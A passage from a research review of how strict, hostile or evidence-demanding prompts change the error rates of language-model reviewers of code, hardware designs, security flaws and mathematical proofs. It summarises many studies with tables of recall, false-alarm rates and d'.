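| Presumption | Most changes like the one below contain a defect. | Criterion |
| Burden of proof | Reject the change unless the evidence convinces you that it is correct. | Criterion |
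| Stated cost | A missed defect costs ten times as much as a false alarm. | Criterion |
| Procedure and evidence | For each possible defect, name a permitted input and work out what the code returns and what the requirement demands. Report the defect only if the two differ. | Both |

The first four replacements contain no information about the code and no method for examining it, so they should affect only how much evidence the reviewer requires to report a defect. This prediction could be wrong. For example, a model that expects a defect might search longer, which would raise its sensitivity.

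The definition of a defect stays fixed because a harsher reviewer could otherwise report more findings by counting matters of style. Prompt length is harder to hold constant. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), replacing a basic prompt with a long, detailed one cut the judges' leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%, at nearly the same accuracy. The procedure variant is the longest of the five, so it needs a control prompt of similar length that adds no requirements.

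### A hostile role and a harsh tone

The third premise concerns the role, and experiments that change only the role give it little support. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave small models six personas, including "Strict" and "Lenient", and had them judge whether answers to mathematical, scientific and general questions were correct, either immediately or after extended reasoning. Each configuration covered 64,824 judgments. The table shows the models' accuracy.

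| Judge | No persona | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, immediate | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, immediate | 87.6% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, immediate | 86.8% | 86.7% | 76.6% |
| Phi-4-mini, with reasoning | 87.6% | 75.7% | 86.5% |

The strict persona did not change the strongest model's score, but it lowered Phi-4-mini's by 11.9 points. Laddha and colleagues attribute the drop to the model second-guessing correct answers. Qwen3-4B improved under all six personas, and slightly more under the lenient one than the strict one. A team that tested only the strict persona would have credited strictness with a gain that any extra line in the prompt might have produced.

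These judges could see the reference answer, so a willingness to agree had much less room to affect their verdicts than it would in an ordinary review. Accuracy can also stay the same while recall and false alarms both rise. The experiment therefore can't rule out that a hostile role helps in open-ended reviewing. The backtest comparison, in which the adversarial role did slightly worse on both measures, is closer to real reviewing, but it was a single run of one model.

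A model's default bias may matter more than the role the prompt assigns it. Dong and colleagues found that two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had opposite biases when judging whether to use a tool. Most of the models they tested leaned against using one, and nearly all of these still did under five rewordings of the question. So a role that corrects one model's leniency may be wrong for its successor.

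Lower scores from a harsher prompt don't necessarily reflect better judgement. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton, at the University of Idaho, had GPT-OSS-120B rate four models' explanations of 400 sentiment classifications, then added three lines to the prompt asking for a "harsh but fair" evaluator. The mean coherence rating fell from 4.89 to 4.50 out of 5 for Command A's explanations and from 4.86 to 3.63 for GPT-OSS's own. The ratings also spread out more, which the editor's note on the piece interprets as a sign of sharper distinctions between good and mediocre work. But nobody had established how coherent the explanations really were, so the harsher ratings may have been more accurate or just lower and noisier. The original prompt already asked for "very critical" evaluations, so the experiment compared two degrees of harshness.

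### Presuming a defect

The presumption line states a base rate, so it should lower the criterion unless the reviewer already objects to almost everything. In Laubrock's study, changing the stated share of AI texts moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, but there was little room for change where a model already gave nearly every text the same answer. The same limit applies to code. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested models on security flaws, and telling them that a bug was present had little effect on most of them, since they already flagged nearly all the patched files.

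The variant reads "Most changes like the one below contain a defect" rather than "This code is broken" because a reviewer given the second wording could not accept a clean item without contradicting the instruction. A request for further findings can also imply that there are defects to find. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) compares one round of review with the same review plus a second round with a request for new errors. Findings per item rose from 9.3 to 15.2. Real errors found rose only from 2.64 to 3.03, while false positives rose from 5.23 to 8.47, or about eight additional false positives for each additional real error.

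### Shifting the burden of proof

The clearest test of strictness alone is *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 12 models classified 1,099 machine-learning proposals as high or low in soundness, with conference reviewers' scores as the answer key. A standard prompt asked for a structured assessment. An "aggressive" one told the model to default to low soundness unless the idea and the experimental design were clearly strong. The aggressive prompt raised average recall from 26.0% to 80.1% and the average false-alarm rate from 8.2% to 63.8%.

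The table shows four of the models under the standard and then the aggressive prompt. The d' values follow from the published rates.

| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.0% → 39.3% | 0.6% → 23.9% | 0.46 → 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.7% → 76.4% | 1.9% → 39.6% | 1.22 → 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% → 72.2% | 2.8% → 33.6% | 1.33 → 1.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% → 100% | 25.4% → 100% | 1.04 → 0 |

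The new burden of proof made the models much more suspicious but no better at telling sound proposals from weak ones. GPT-5.4 was the best of the 12 models at catching weak proposals under the standard prompt, but it rejected everything under the aggressive prompt. GPT-5.4-mini rejected almost everything. Among the other ten models, d' fell in most and rose by no more than about 0.05 in the rest, though unequal curves could lower d' without any real loss of sensitivity.

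That can still be an improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 had been far too lenient, and its macro F1, which averages performance on the two classes, rose from 60.2 to 69.1. But the sentence that helped Claude made GPT-5.4 useless as a filter, so a team needs to test a burden of proof on the model it will use before choosing it.

### Stating the cost of each error

A stated cost is a more exact way to set the criterion, at least in principle. If *p* is the probability of a defect, objecting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm, and accepting has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. Objecting is cheaper when *p* exceeds

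cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) uses this threshold to test models on emergency triage. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should object whenever the probability of a defect is above 1/11, or about 9%.

The course prompt in University of Wisconsin–Madison DSI's *Guide* to adversarial code review includes a looser instruction: "Favor false positives over false negatives." It gives no ratio, so it could justify almost any threshold below one half. The prompt also asks the model to "be skeptical" and to look for five kinds of problem, from departures from the specification to code that might confuse a new developer. If the prompt produces more findings than a neutral one, the line about false positives may not be the reason. To handle false alarms, the course requires students to mark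 each finding as valid or false and explain why, citing specific evidence.

A model given a numerical cost ratio may not use it. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that models without special training fail to apply stated costs even in simple two-way decisions. One way to help them is to add a plain direction. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) includes a version of its prompt that adds advice after the cost ratio on which way to err "when uncertain". This advice should be tested in a separate version of the prompt, since a model can follow it while ignoring the ratio.

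### Demanding evidence

Prompts often combine a harsh tone with a demand for evidence, but the two have different effects. "Be ruthless" encourages the reviewer to raise objections, while "Show the input that breaks it" makes unsupported objections harder to raise, and looking for that input may expose a defect.

The `last_entries` review illustrates both effects. A reviewer that works through permitted inputs has a good chance of trying n = 0 and finding that the function returns the whole list. If it tries an n greater than the list's length and traces the slice correctly, it sees that the result meets the requirement and drops the claim about an index error. It must also drop the claim about a crash on None, because None isn't a permitted input. The same line of the instruction can therefore both raise recall and lower the false-alarm rate, which changing the threshold cannot do.

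A better question can also fail to help until the verifier has evidence to check the answer against. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes verifiers that judged 46 false answers, which other models had given after reading misleadingly worded output from software tools. Changing the verifier's question did not reduce false acceptance, adding the relevant facts reduced it partly, and doing both eliminated it. Because all 46 answers were false, the result can't rule out that the verifiers became more suspicious of answers in general.

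Cai and colleagues tested the two kinds of instruction separately on ten judges that saw persuasive explanations. On average, telling the judges to decide conservatively made them reject 25% more wrong answers, and telling them to answer the question before judging made them reject 13% more. The effect of the conservative instruction ranged from a gain of 22.7 points in Gemma 3-12B to a loss of 1.0 point in InternVL3.5-8B.

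Procedures for reviewing manuscripts have given mixed results. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a verification-oriented prompt raised the share of 145 known errors detected from 12.1% to 22.2%, but a detection rate alone can't show whether the model checked better or just complained more. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) counted false flags on clean papers. A structured prompt reduced GPT-5.5's flags on machine-learning papers from 131 to 69 and its false flags from 12 to 9. But the share of flags that were false rose from 9% to 13%, because most of the flags that disappeared had not been false.

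A demand for evidence can suppress real findings in code review too. A race condition depends on the timing of two processes, so there may be no single input that triggers it reliably, and a reviewer that must name one won't report the defect. A model that can't run the code may also predict its output incorrectly and present that prediction as proof. The evidence required therefore has to suit the kind of defect: an input with the expected and actual outputs for a wrong result, a sequence of events for a race condition, or a path from untrusted data to a dangerous operation for a security flaw.

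## Reviewing code

Most researchers who study code review ask a model whether a program meets a written requirement. Security researchers ask whether an attacker could exploit the code, and most tests of attacker roles come from their field. The difference matters because people can disagree about what a requirement demands, whereas a working exploit proves there is a defect.

### Asking for more than a verdict

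In a March 2026 study, Jin and Chen measured how a reviewer's verdicts change when the prompt calls for more than a verdict. They used more than 700 Python tasks from three standard benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs), each with one correct and one buggy solution. Five models judged every program under three prompts. The shortest prompt called for only a yes-or-no answer on whether the code met the requirement. A longer one also called for a brief explanation, and the longest added corrected code if the answer was no.

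With the shortest prompt, GPT-4o accepted 19 of the roughly 510 buggy MBPP programs and rejected 184 of the correct ones. When it also had to explain its answer, it accepted no buggy programs but rejected about 380 correct ones. Requiring an explanation therefore caught 19 more bugs but added about 200 false alarms. Also asking for a fix added about 70 more false alarms, for a total of 451, even though no bugs remained to be caught.

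The table gives recall and then the false-alarm rate on MBPP for all five models.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% / 35.9% | 100% / 74.1% | about 100% / 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% / 34.7% | 88.9% / 35.1% | 92.3% / 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.4% / 58.5% | 93.1% / 55.7% | 94.6% / 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% / 74.7% | 99.6% / 91.9% | 98.1% / 88.2% |
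| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 94.8% / 60.9% | 92.9% / 47.8% | 95.7% / 74.3% |

The longest prompt raised both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate in all five models compared with the shortest prompt, and it did the same on HumanEval. In Claude and Gemini, this was almost entirely a change of criterion. Claude's d' on MBPP was 1.29 under both prompts, and Gemini's went from 1.66 to 1.69. In Llama and Mistral, d' fell. The explanation alone had less consistent effects. It made Mistral more lenient, so the model caught slightly fewer bugs and rejected far fewer correct programs.

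None of these prompts was hostile. The published version introduces the reviewer as a senior software engineer and asks an even-handed question. The result is still relevant to adversarial framing, because hostile prompts usually demand explanations and often fixes too. A team that replaces a yes-or-no question with "You are a harsh critic. List the faults and correct them" could see false alarms rise because of the demands alone, and wrongly blame the hostility. Even with the shortest prompt, these models also rejected between 35% and 75% of the correct MBPP solutions, so there was little leniency for a hostile role to remove.

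Jin and Chen also sorted the 4,190 explanations that the models gave for rejecting correct code. In nearly half (48%), the model alleged a logic error, often without an example that anyone could check. In another 14% it relied on a requirement that was not in the task, in 13% it alleged an error at a boundary, such as the last step of a loop, and in 12% it misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so telling a reviewer to ignore style would prevent few of these false alarms. Requiring it to give an input on which the code fails would probably prevent many more.

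Both longer prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not inform the verdict and sometimes contradicted it. The researchers found 61 such contradictions in GPT-4o's answers. In 93% of them, GPT-4o rejected the code but gave an explanation that read as approval.

The earlier *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) tested two prompts that put the analysis first and ask for no fix. One has the model list what the code is required to do and then check each item. The other has it describe the required and actual behaviour separately, then compare them. GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct HumanEval solutions with the plain question, 72.0% with the list and 85.4% with the comparison. On MBPP, however, the list lowered acceptance from 63.7% to 48.3%. The study included only correct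 programs, so a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%.

### Running the proposed fix

The 2026 study also includes a filter for false alarms that uses the model's own fix as evidence. When a model rejects a program and supplies a correction, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on further tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. The filter overturns the rejection if both versions pass and behave alike, since the fix was then unnecessary, or if the original passes and the fix fails. If only the fix passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and has the model judge again, at most twice.

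The filter cut the average false-alarm rate across the five models from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, and it let few extra bugs through. GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on MBPP fell from 88.7% to 40.0%, while the share of buggy programs it accepted rose from zero to 0.4%. On QuixBugs, whose tests are often shallow, four of the five models accepted 2.5 percentage points more of the buggy programs.

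These figures probably overstate how useful the filter would be in practice. A correct solution passes the benchmark's tests, so the filter has access to something close to the answer key. A team with equally thorough tests would run them before asking a model to review the code. Other teams would have to rely on the generated tests, which the study did not evaluate on their own.

### Hardware designs

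In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) found a similar imbalance in hardware code, which describes digital circuits in languages such as Verilog. The benchmark has 114 pairs of modules, each with a shared specification, in which simulation confirms that one module works and the other fails. In 97 pairs, the fault is a real mistake by a code-writing model, and engineers wrote the other 17 faults by hand. Twelve models reviewed the modules one at a time, without running them.

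Eleven of the twelve missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. All twelve together produced 325 false alarms and 59 misses. Some objections rested on misapplied Verilog rules, and others on invented requirements about timing or coding conventions. The prompt may have contributed to the false alarms, because every version told the reviewer not to assume that syntactically valid code is correct, without a matching warning against false alarms.

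In the standard version, the model gave its verdict and then a short reason. Mahmud also tested a version in which the model traced the signals step by step before giving its verdict. The table shows the change for seven of the models.

| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% → 98.2% | 1.8% → 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.1% → 100% | 5.3% → 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% → 96.5% | 28.9% → 19.3% |
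| Gemma 4 31B | 96.5% → 96.5% | 38.6% → 15.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 97.4% → 86.0% | 53.5% → 18.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% → 91.2% | 58.8% → 19.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% → 64.0% | 41.2% → 28.9% |

Accuracy rose by almost the same amount for Gemma (11.4 points) and GPT-4.1 mini (11.8 points), but for different reasons. Gemma rejected fewer correct modules without missing any more bugs, and its d' rose from about 2.1 to 2.8. GPT-4.1 mini mostly became less likely to reject modules, whether correct or buggy, and its d' rose only from about 1.85 to 1.98. A team that cares much more about missed bugs than false alarms might reasonably prefer the original prompt for GPT-4.1 mini.

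Mahmud then tested the order of the answer separately from the instruction to trace the signals, using Gemma and the two GPT-4.1 models. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by about 8 points on average, even without the instruction. Asking for the trace after the verdict lowered it by about 1 point. Asking for the trace and putting the reason first raised it by 13. In one response, Gemma declared a module correct and only then identified the bug, writing, "This is XOR. The spec asks for XNOR." This may also explain why Jin and Chen's requests for explanations did not improve sensitivity.

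Combining models helped little because the best single reviewers were already right about 97% of the time. When Mahmud chose three models from different providers without looking at the test items, their majority vote was right 97.4% of the time, the same as the best single model. Taking the majority of five answers from one model did not help either, because the five answers usually agreed, even when they were wrong.

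The rule for combining verdicts had more effect on whether errors were missed bugs or false alarms. A veto rule rejects a module if any reviewer objects. Applied to Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, it caught every bug but rejected 14.0% of the correct modules. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone also caught every bug and rejected 13.2%, so adding Haiku only added one false alarm. Requiring both Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro to object before rejecting a module lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.9% but missed 3.5% of bugs. Those two models agreed on 219 of the 228 modules and were right on 217 of those. A team could settle the other nine by simulation.

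Mahmud also checked whether the reviewers had rejected faulty modules for the right reason. Two models judged the explanations for all 1,309 correct rejections, a third settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation the models labelled false. The reviewers named the real defect in about 94% of the rejections. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, rejecting 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explaining the fault in only 41%.

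The benchmark also gives two reasons for caution about recall figures. On 42 designs that had both a real bug and an injected one, the models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 cases and the injected one in 9 of 504, so studies that use injected bugs, as Jin and Chen's does in part, may overstate recall. Mahmud also removed six pairs in which the supposedly faulty module was sound and had failed only because of how the simulator worked. These pairs had accounted for half of all apparent misses.

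### Larger changes

Both studies used short, self-contained programs, in which reviewers catch nearly every bug. Real pull requests are much harder. Pereira and colleagues tested reviewers on 174 pull requests from their benchmark that had each introduced a known defect, and even the best systems found only about a third. Reviewers of pull requests therefore have far more room to improve their recall, and results from short functions may underestimate how many more defects a stricter instruction could help them find.

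Pereira and colleagues tried to improve reviews by having each model criticise its own review and then revise it. Compared with a single pass, this raised the share of known defects found by 3 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model and on which judge scored the comments. It also raised the share of useful comments for all four models. The gain in detection was not statistically significant for GPT-5.2, the strongest model in a single pass. The benchmark has no clean pull requests, so it could not measure whether revision also made the models more likely to reject sound changes.

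### Attacker roles in security review

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of framing alone in code review. They gave eight models vulnerable and safe code in three programming languages and changed only the text around it. In one comparison, they asked models either to verify that code meets security standards or to identify security threats. On average, framing shifted the verdicts more than the stated reputation of the code's author or the result of an earlier scan did.

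Alarming wording did not make the models better at detecting vulnerabilities. Recall and the false-alarm rate changed by nearly equal amounts, and precision stayed almost flat, which is consistent with a change in how readily the models called code vulnerable. Shahriar and colleagues also found that models often changed their verdict from safe to vulnerable without identifying the vulnerability. The answer format limited each explanation to ten words, which the researchers acknowledge may have constrained the models' reasoning. The experiment therefore shows how framing affects reviewers that have little room to present evidence.

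Telling a reviewer what to look for seems to help more than elaborate wording. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), prompts that named specific types of vulnerability led to more detections than open-ended ones, while the choice between simple and advanced wording had little overall effect. Half of the models wrote their longest reports in response to the prompt that took the least effort to write, and one report by Claude listed 48 findings.

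In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tested a full attacker prompt on about 150 files from a production system whose vulnerabilities were not yet public. Their minimal prompt asked only for a review for security vulnerabilities. Their engineered prompt described the reviewer as a world-class security researcher who thinks like an attacker, listed about 27 categories of vulnerability, and told the reviewer to check whether existing safeguards already block an attack.

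The table compares the two prompts' results, averaged over two runs. The false-report rate is the share of a model's security reports that later checks rejected or could not confirm. It therefore equals one minus precision and is not a false-alarm rate.

| Model | Confirmed vulnerabilities | False-report rate | Confirmed ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 → 86.5 | 10.0% → 6.5% | 25.5 → 26.0 |
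| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 → 91.5 | 18.4% → 11.2% | 34.5 → 32.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 → 71.5 | 13.3% → 28.4% | 17.0 → 51.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 → 21.0 | 32.3% → 20.8% | 2.5 → 1.5 |

With the attacker prompt, all four models found more vulnerabilities, and for three of them a smaller share of the reports was wrong. A lower criterion for reporting problems would normally raise that share on its own. This may have happened with GLM-5.1, which produced about 41 more confirmed vulnerabilities and about 24 more false reports. Only GLM-5.1 clearly found more ordinary bugs, so the prompt seems to have directed the other models towards security problems without making them more thorough in general.

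The role may have contributed little to these gains, since the list of categories and the advice on safeguards changed at the same time. The number of vulnerabilities a model found under the minimal prompt could also vary by a third between runs, so GPT-5.5's gain of 6.5 vulnerabilities is hard to distinguish from noise. Each model also rechecked its own reports before the researchers counted them, so the false-report rates partly reflect how strictly it checked.

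*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested a prompt that cast the reviewer as a penetration tester, a specialist who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, and required it to cite a specific class of weakness. All five reviewers missed a smaller share of vulnerabilities with this prompt. Steinberg and Gal measured false alarms for only one small model, which wrongly flagged 4.6% of 608 real pull requests, and they did not measure the rate under a neutral prompt.

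### Prosecution and defence

Some systems balance the attacker with a defender. In *Let the Trial Begin*, Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2025) built VulTrial, which stages a trial for each function. A "security researcher" agent lists possible vulnerabilities, and a "code author" agent either refutes each one or concedes it and proposes a fix. A "moderator" summarises both sides, and a "review board" gives the verdict. The system flags the function only if the board finds at least one vulnerability valid, severe and in need of an immediate fix.

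The researchers tested VulTrial on 435 pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one safe, that share at least 80% of their text. Their main score is the share of pairs in which the system judges both functions correctly. With GPT-4o, it rose from 9.2% for a single reviewer to 18.6% for VulTrial, a reported improvement of 102%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each function. A single reviewer that passes nearly everything scores low mainly because it gives both functions in a pair the same verdict.

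Recall and the false-alarm rate follow from the published results for pairs. Recall is the share of pairs the system judged correctly plus the share in which it flagged both functions. The false-alarm rate is the share in which it flagged both plus the share in which it got both wrong. GPTLens, an earlier system in the table, uses one agent to list vulnerabilities and a harsh critic to score them.

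| System, using GPT-4o | Pairs judged correctly | Recall | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reviewer | 9.2% | 19.1% | 16.6% | 0.10 |
| GPTLens | 10.1% | 65.5% | 61.8% | 0.10 |
| VulTrial | 18.6% | 59.8% | 52.6% | 0.18 |
| VulTrial with a trained moderator | 22.1% | 57.5% | 47.1% | 0.26 |
| The same without the code author | 14.5% | 78.2% | 73.6% | 0.15 |

The trial mostly made GPT-4o flag more code as vulnerable. Recall exceeded the false-alarm rate by 2.5 points for the single reviewer and by 7.1 points for VulTrial, but with 435 pairs, that improvement could be due to chance. GPTLens's harsh critic did not prevent false alarms either. Its first agent typically listed six possible vulnerabilities per function, and the critic scored most functions high enough to count as vulnerable.

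The code author, which acts as the defender, did make VulTrial flag less code. Without it, the share of pairs in which VulTrial flagged both functions rose from 35.4% to 63.7%. The researchers also trained the code author on 50 pairs of examples. Before training, it conceded about twice as many vulnerabilities as it refuted; afterward, it refuted four for every one it conceded. Recall fell from 59.8% to 20.9% and the false-alarm rate from 52.6% to 15.9%, leaving d' almost unchanged at 0.19. The training therefore mainly raised the threshold for flagging code, which a hostile reviewer lowers.

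Adding two more rounds of discussion did not help. Recall rose from 57.5% to 63.2%, but the false-alarm rate also rose, from 47.1% to 56.1%, as the code author conceded more often. Removing the moderator appears to have cut correct pairs from 22.1% to 7.4%. However, all four published figures for that test are identical to those for another version of the system, in which three agents had extra training, so one set may be a copying error.

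GPT-4o is an old model, and stronger ones may make better use of a trial. VulTrial later became one module of a pipeline described in *TitanCA* (2026). According to the paper's title, the pipeline discovered more than 100 catalogued vulnerabilities, but other modules screen the code before and after the trial. A second agent can also have a less one-sided job, like the critic in *Adversarial Review* (2026), which looks for both spurious findings and missed bugs.

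### Why an exploit may change the effect of the role

A hostile role encourages a reviewer to look for grounds to object. Whether that produces real findings probably depends on what counts as grounds. Suppose the comment above `last_entries` said only "Return recent log entries safely." A hostile reviewer could complain that the function crashes on None, accepts a negative n or copies a large list, and nothing in the requirement would contradict it. The harder the reviewer is pushed to object, the more meanings it can find in "safely". Similarly, Jin and Chen's models rejected correct programs for breaking requirements that the tasks did not contain.

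Now suppose the function is part of a web service that limits users to 50 entries by rejecting any n above 50. A reviewer in the role of an attacker looks for a way to read more than 50. It may try n = 0, which passes the check and returns the whole log. It can state the request, the path through the code and the result, and a developer can confirm all three. The objection about None fails because a user controls n but not the log. The attacker role gives the reviewer a reason to search, and requiring an exploit rules out objections that an attacker couldn't use.

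The security studies fit this account only loosely. Alarming wording did not improve detection in the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, which limited reviewers' explanations to ten words. VulTrial's agents saw each function in isolation and often could not have determined whether an attacker could reach it. Results were better in the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, which used an engineered prompt to restrict reports to exploitable vulnerabilities and let agents investigate the surrounding files. But these studies also used different models and code, and none tested the attacker role with and without a demand for an exploit. That comparison would be needed to separate the effect of the role from that of the demand.

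Requiring a reviewer to provide an exploit has the same limits as requiring other kinds of evidence. The reviewer may omit serious bugs that an attacker cannot exploit, such as code that totals the wrong column in a report, and it may invent an exploit if it only has to describe one. In one case in *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 agents, including dedicated adversarial reviewers, endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, and a single practical test refuted it.

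## Reviewing proofs

A developer can settle many disputes about code by running it. A proof in ordinary language offers no such test. A counterexample can show that a claim is false, but many objections to proofs concern steps that are true and poorly supported, and how much support a step needs depends on who will read it. (A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so the question of strictness arises mainly for proofs in ordinary language.)

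### Errors, gaps and conventions

Suppose a proof must show that *n*³ − *n* is a multiple of 24 whenever *n* is odd. The expression factors as (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1), and one of any three consecutive integers is a multiple of 3. The proof must still show that (*n* − 1)(*n* + 1) is a multiple of 8. Here are three ways of writing that step.

| The step | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| Both numbers are even, and the product of two even numbers is a multiple of 8. | The step is false, since 2 × 6 = 12. |
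| They are consecutive even numbers, so their product is a multiple of 8. | There is a gap. The reader must add that one of the two is a multiple of 4. |
| They are consecutive even numbers, so one is a multiple of 4 and the product is a multiple of 8. | Nothing, although the proof never says why a multiple of both 3 and 8 is a multiple of 24. |

All three versions reach a true conclusion. A strict reader, who accepts no step without a justification, rejects all three. A fair reader also rejects the first, because it contains a false step, but probably accepts the second. The fair reader accepts the third because mathematicians by convention leave the kind of fact it omits unstated.

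*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a pipeline that has one model call write a solution to an olympiad problem and another criticise it, then revises the solution. The reviewer is instructed to sort its objections into critical errors, which break the chain of logic, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. It stops checking anything that depends on a critical error, but when it finds a gap, it assumes the step is true and continues checking.

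In Huang and Yang's experience, the reviewer seldom missed a critical error, and the errors it called critical almost always needed some revision. The gaps it reported were less reliable, and some were hardly more than trivial statements. Huang and Yang add that minor gaps "may not even be well defined", because one reader's gap is another's concise argument. They give no counts for these observations.

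For *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), researchers read 17 solutions on which their reviewer, GPT-OSS-120B, disagreed with the stronger GPT-5.4. They found GPT-OSS-120B wrong on 13. It had accepted ten flawed solutions, many of them incomplete but on the right track, and rejected three sound ones. Two solutions drew an objection because they reused an argument for a similar case without explaining the analogy. Most of the mistakes, among both the wrong acceptances and the wrong rejections, concerned how much an author may leave out.

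Reviewers also fill gaps without mentioning them. In a *LogicGraph* (2026) example, a solution concludes from two facts that a system is "controlled" but never cites the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, while the language-model judges accepted it, apparently because the missing rule was easy to supply. Naik and colleagues saw the same thing in olympiad proofs, where GPT-OSS-120B invented a missing justification and then accepted the proof. Telling a reviewer not to fill gaps therefore addresses a real failure, but it may also make the reviewer reject every proof that relies on its reader's knowledge.

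### Twelve prompts for the same proofs

In their April 2026 study, Naik and colleagues first tested six models with three prompts from earlier benchmarks. One gives minimal instructions, one uses a marking rubric, and one, called GIMO, requires a strict step-by-step check. GIMO cut misses to nearly zero in most models, but it also lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, by a reported 27.3%.

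If that figure is in percentage points, the false-alarm rate must have risen by at least 55 points unless recall fell, because sound proofs count for half of balanced accuracy. A lower criterion could account for the whole rise. For example, a reviewer with a d' of 2.3 and no bias has a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. If it lowers its criterion until it rejects 80% of sound proofs, it catches 99.9% of flawed ones, and its balanced accuracy drops to 60%. The result gives no evidence that GIMO improved sensitivity. Naik and colleagues suspect that checking one step at a time made models overlook parts of a proof that resolve an apparent local problem, so the procedure may have contributed to the false alarms along with the strictness.

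On average, the four smaller models missed 13.3 percentage points more of the flawed proofs than the two frontier models did, but their false-alarm rate differed by only 1.1 points. The smaller models therefore had lower sensitivity, meaning they were worse at telling flawed proofs from sound ones.

The researchers then looked for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B name the right error. They had Claude Code write and revise prompts until almost every one of 140 flawed proofs had at least one prompt that exposed its recorded error. The search produced twelve prompts, including the standard one with minimal instructions. The table describes five of them and how GPT-OSS-120B performed with each.

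| Prompt | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Decide whether the solution is logically sound and reaches the right answer. | The most misses of any prompt |
| Strict Grader | Pretend not to know much mathematics, fill no gaps, and quote and examine every passage. | Disagreed with False Lemma Verifier on 51% of the problems |
| Extreme Skeptic | Presume that the proof is incorrect, and reject it on any doubt about any step. | Few misses but more false alarms |
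| False Lemma Verifier | Try to refute each stated lemma with a simple counterexample. | Very few false alarms but many misses |
| Proof Repair | Try to repair the proof, and reject it if it needs repair. | Caught an incomplete case analysis that the standard prompt had let pass |

The highest false-alarm rate among the twelve prompts was 37.3%. Strict prompts missed fewer flawed proofs but rejected more sound ones, and lenient prompts did the reverse, as happens when the criterion for rejecting a proof changes. Extreme Skeptic, a strict prompt, named the right error in only 108 of the 140 flawed proofs, while at least one of the twelve prompts did so in 137. The prompts evidently lead reviewers to look for different things, and a reviewer searching for a counterexample to a lemma can find an error that a merely suspicious one overlooks.

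The figure of 137 counts a success by any of the twelve prompts. Rejecting every proof that any of them flagged would give a false-alarm rate at least as high as that of the worst single prompt. Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search for the combination with the best balanced accuracy. The resulting set makes twelve calls, five with one general prompt and seven with specialised ones, and rejects a proof if at least five calls flag it.

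The first automatic search, rewarded only for catching errors, had produced a skeptic that rejects a proof on any doubt. The second search, which rewarded accepting sound proofs equally, also dropped that rule from the skeptic's prompt. The new prompt still casts the reviewer as "an extremely skeptical mathematics professor", but it asks for "only real flaws, not nitpicks" and accepts gaps that a reader could trivially fill.

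With the combined prompts, GPT-OSS-120B missed 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of sound ones, which gives a d' of about 2.2 and no bias. Both error rates were lower than before, so sensitivity improved. The improvement seems to have come from the variety of the checks. One long prompt containing all the instructions did about as well as an ordinary prompt. Running the best single prompt twelve times did worse than the varied set, even though the researchers chose its voting threshold after seeing the results.

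### Repeating a neutral check

A team can also make a reviewer stricter without changing a word of its instructions, by running a neutral check several times under a veto rule. Suppose one check flags a flawed proof with probability *h* and a sound proof with probability *f*. Under a veto, a proof passes only if every check passes it. If the *n* checks err independently, a flawed proof passes all of them with probability (1 − *h*)ⁿ and a sound proof with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The rates for the whole procedure are therefore:

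recall = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

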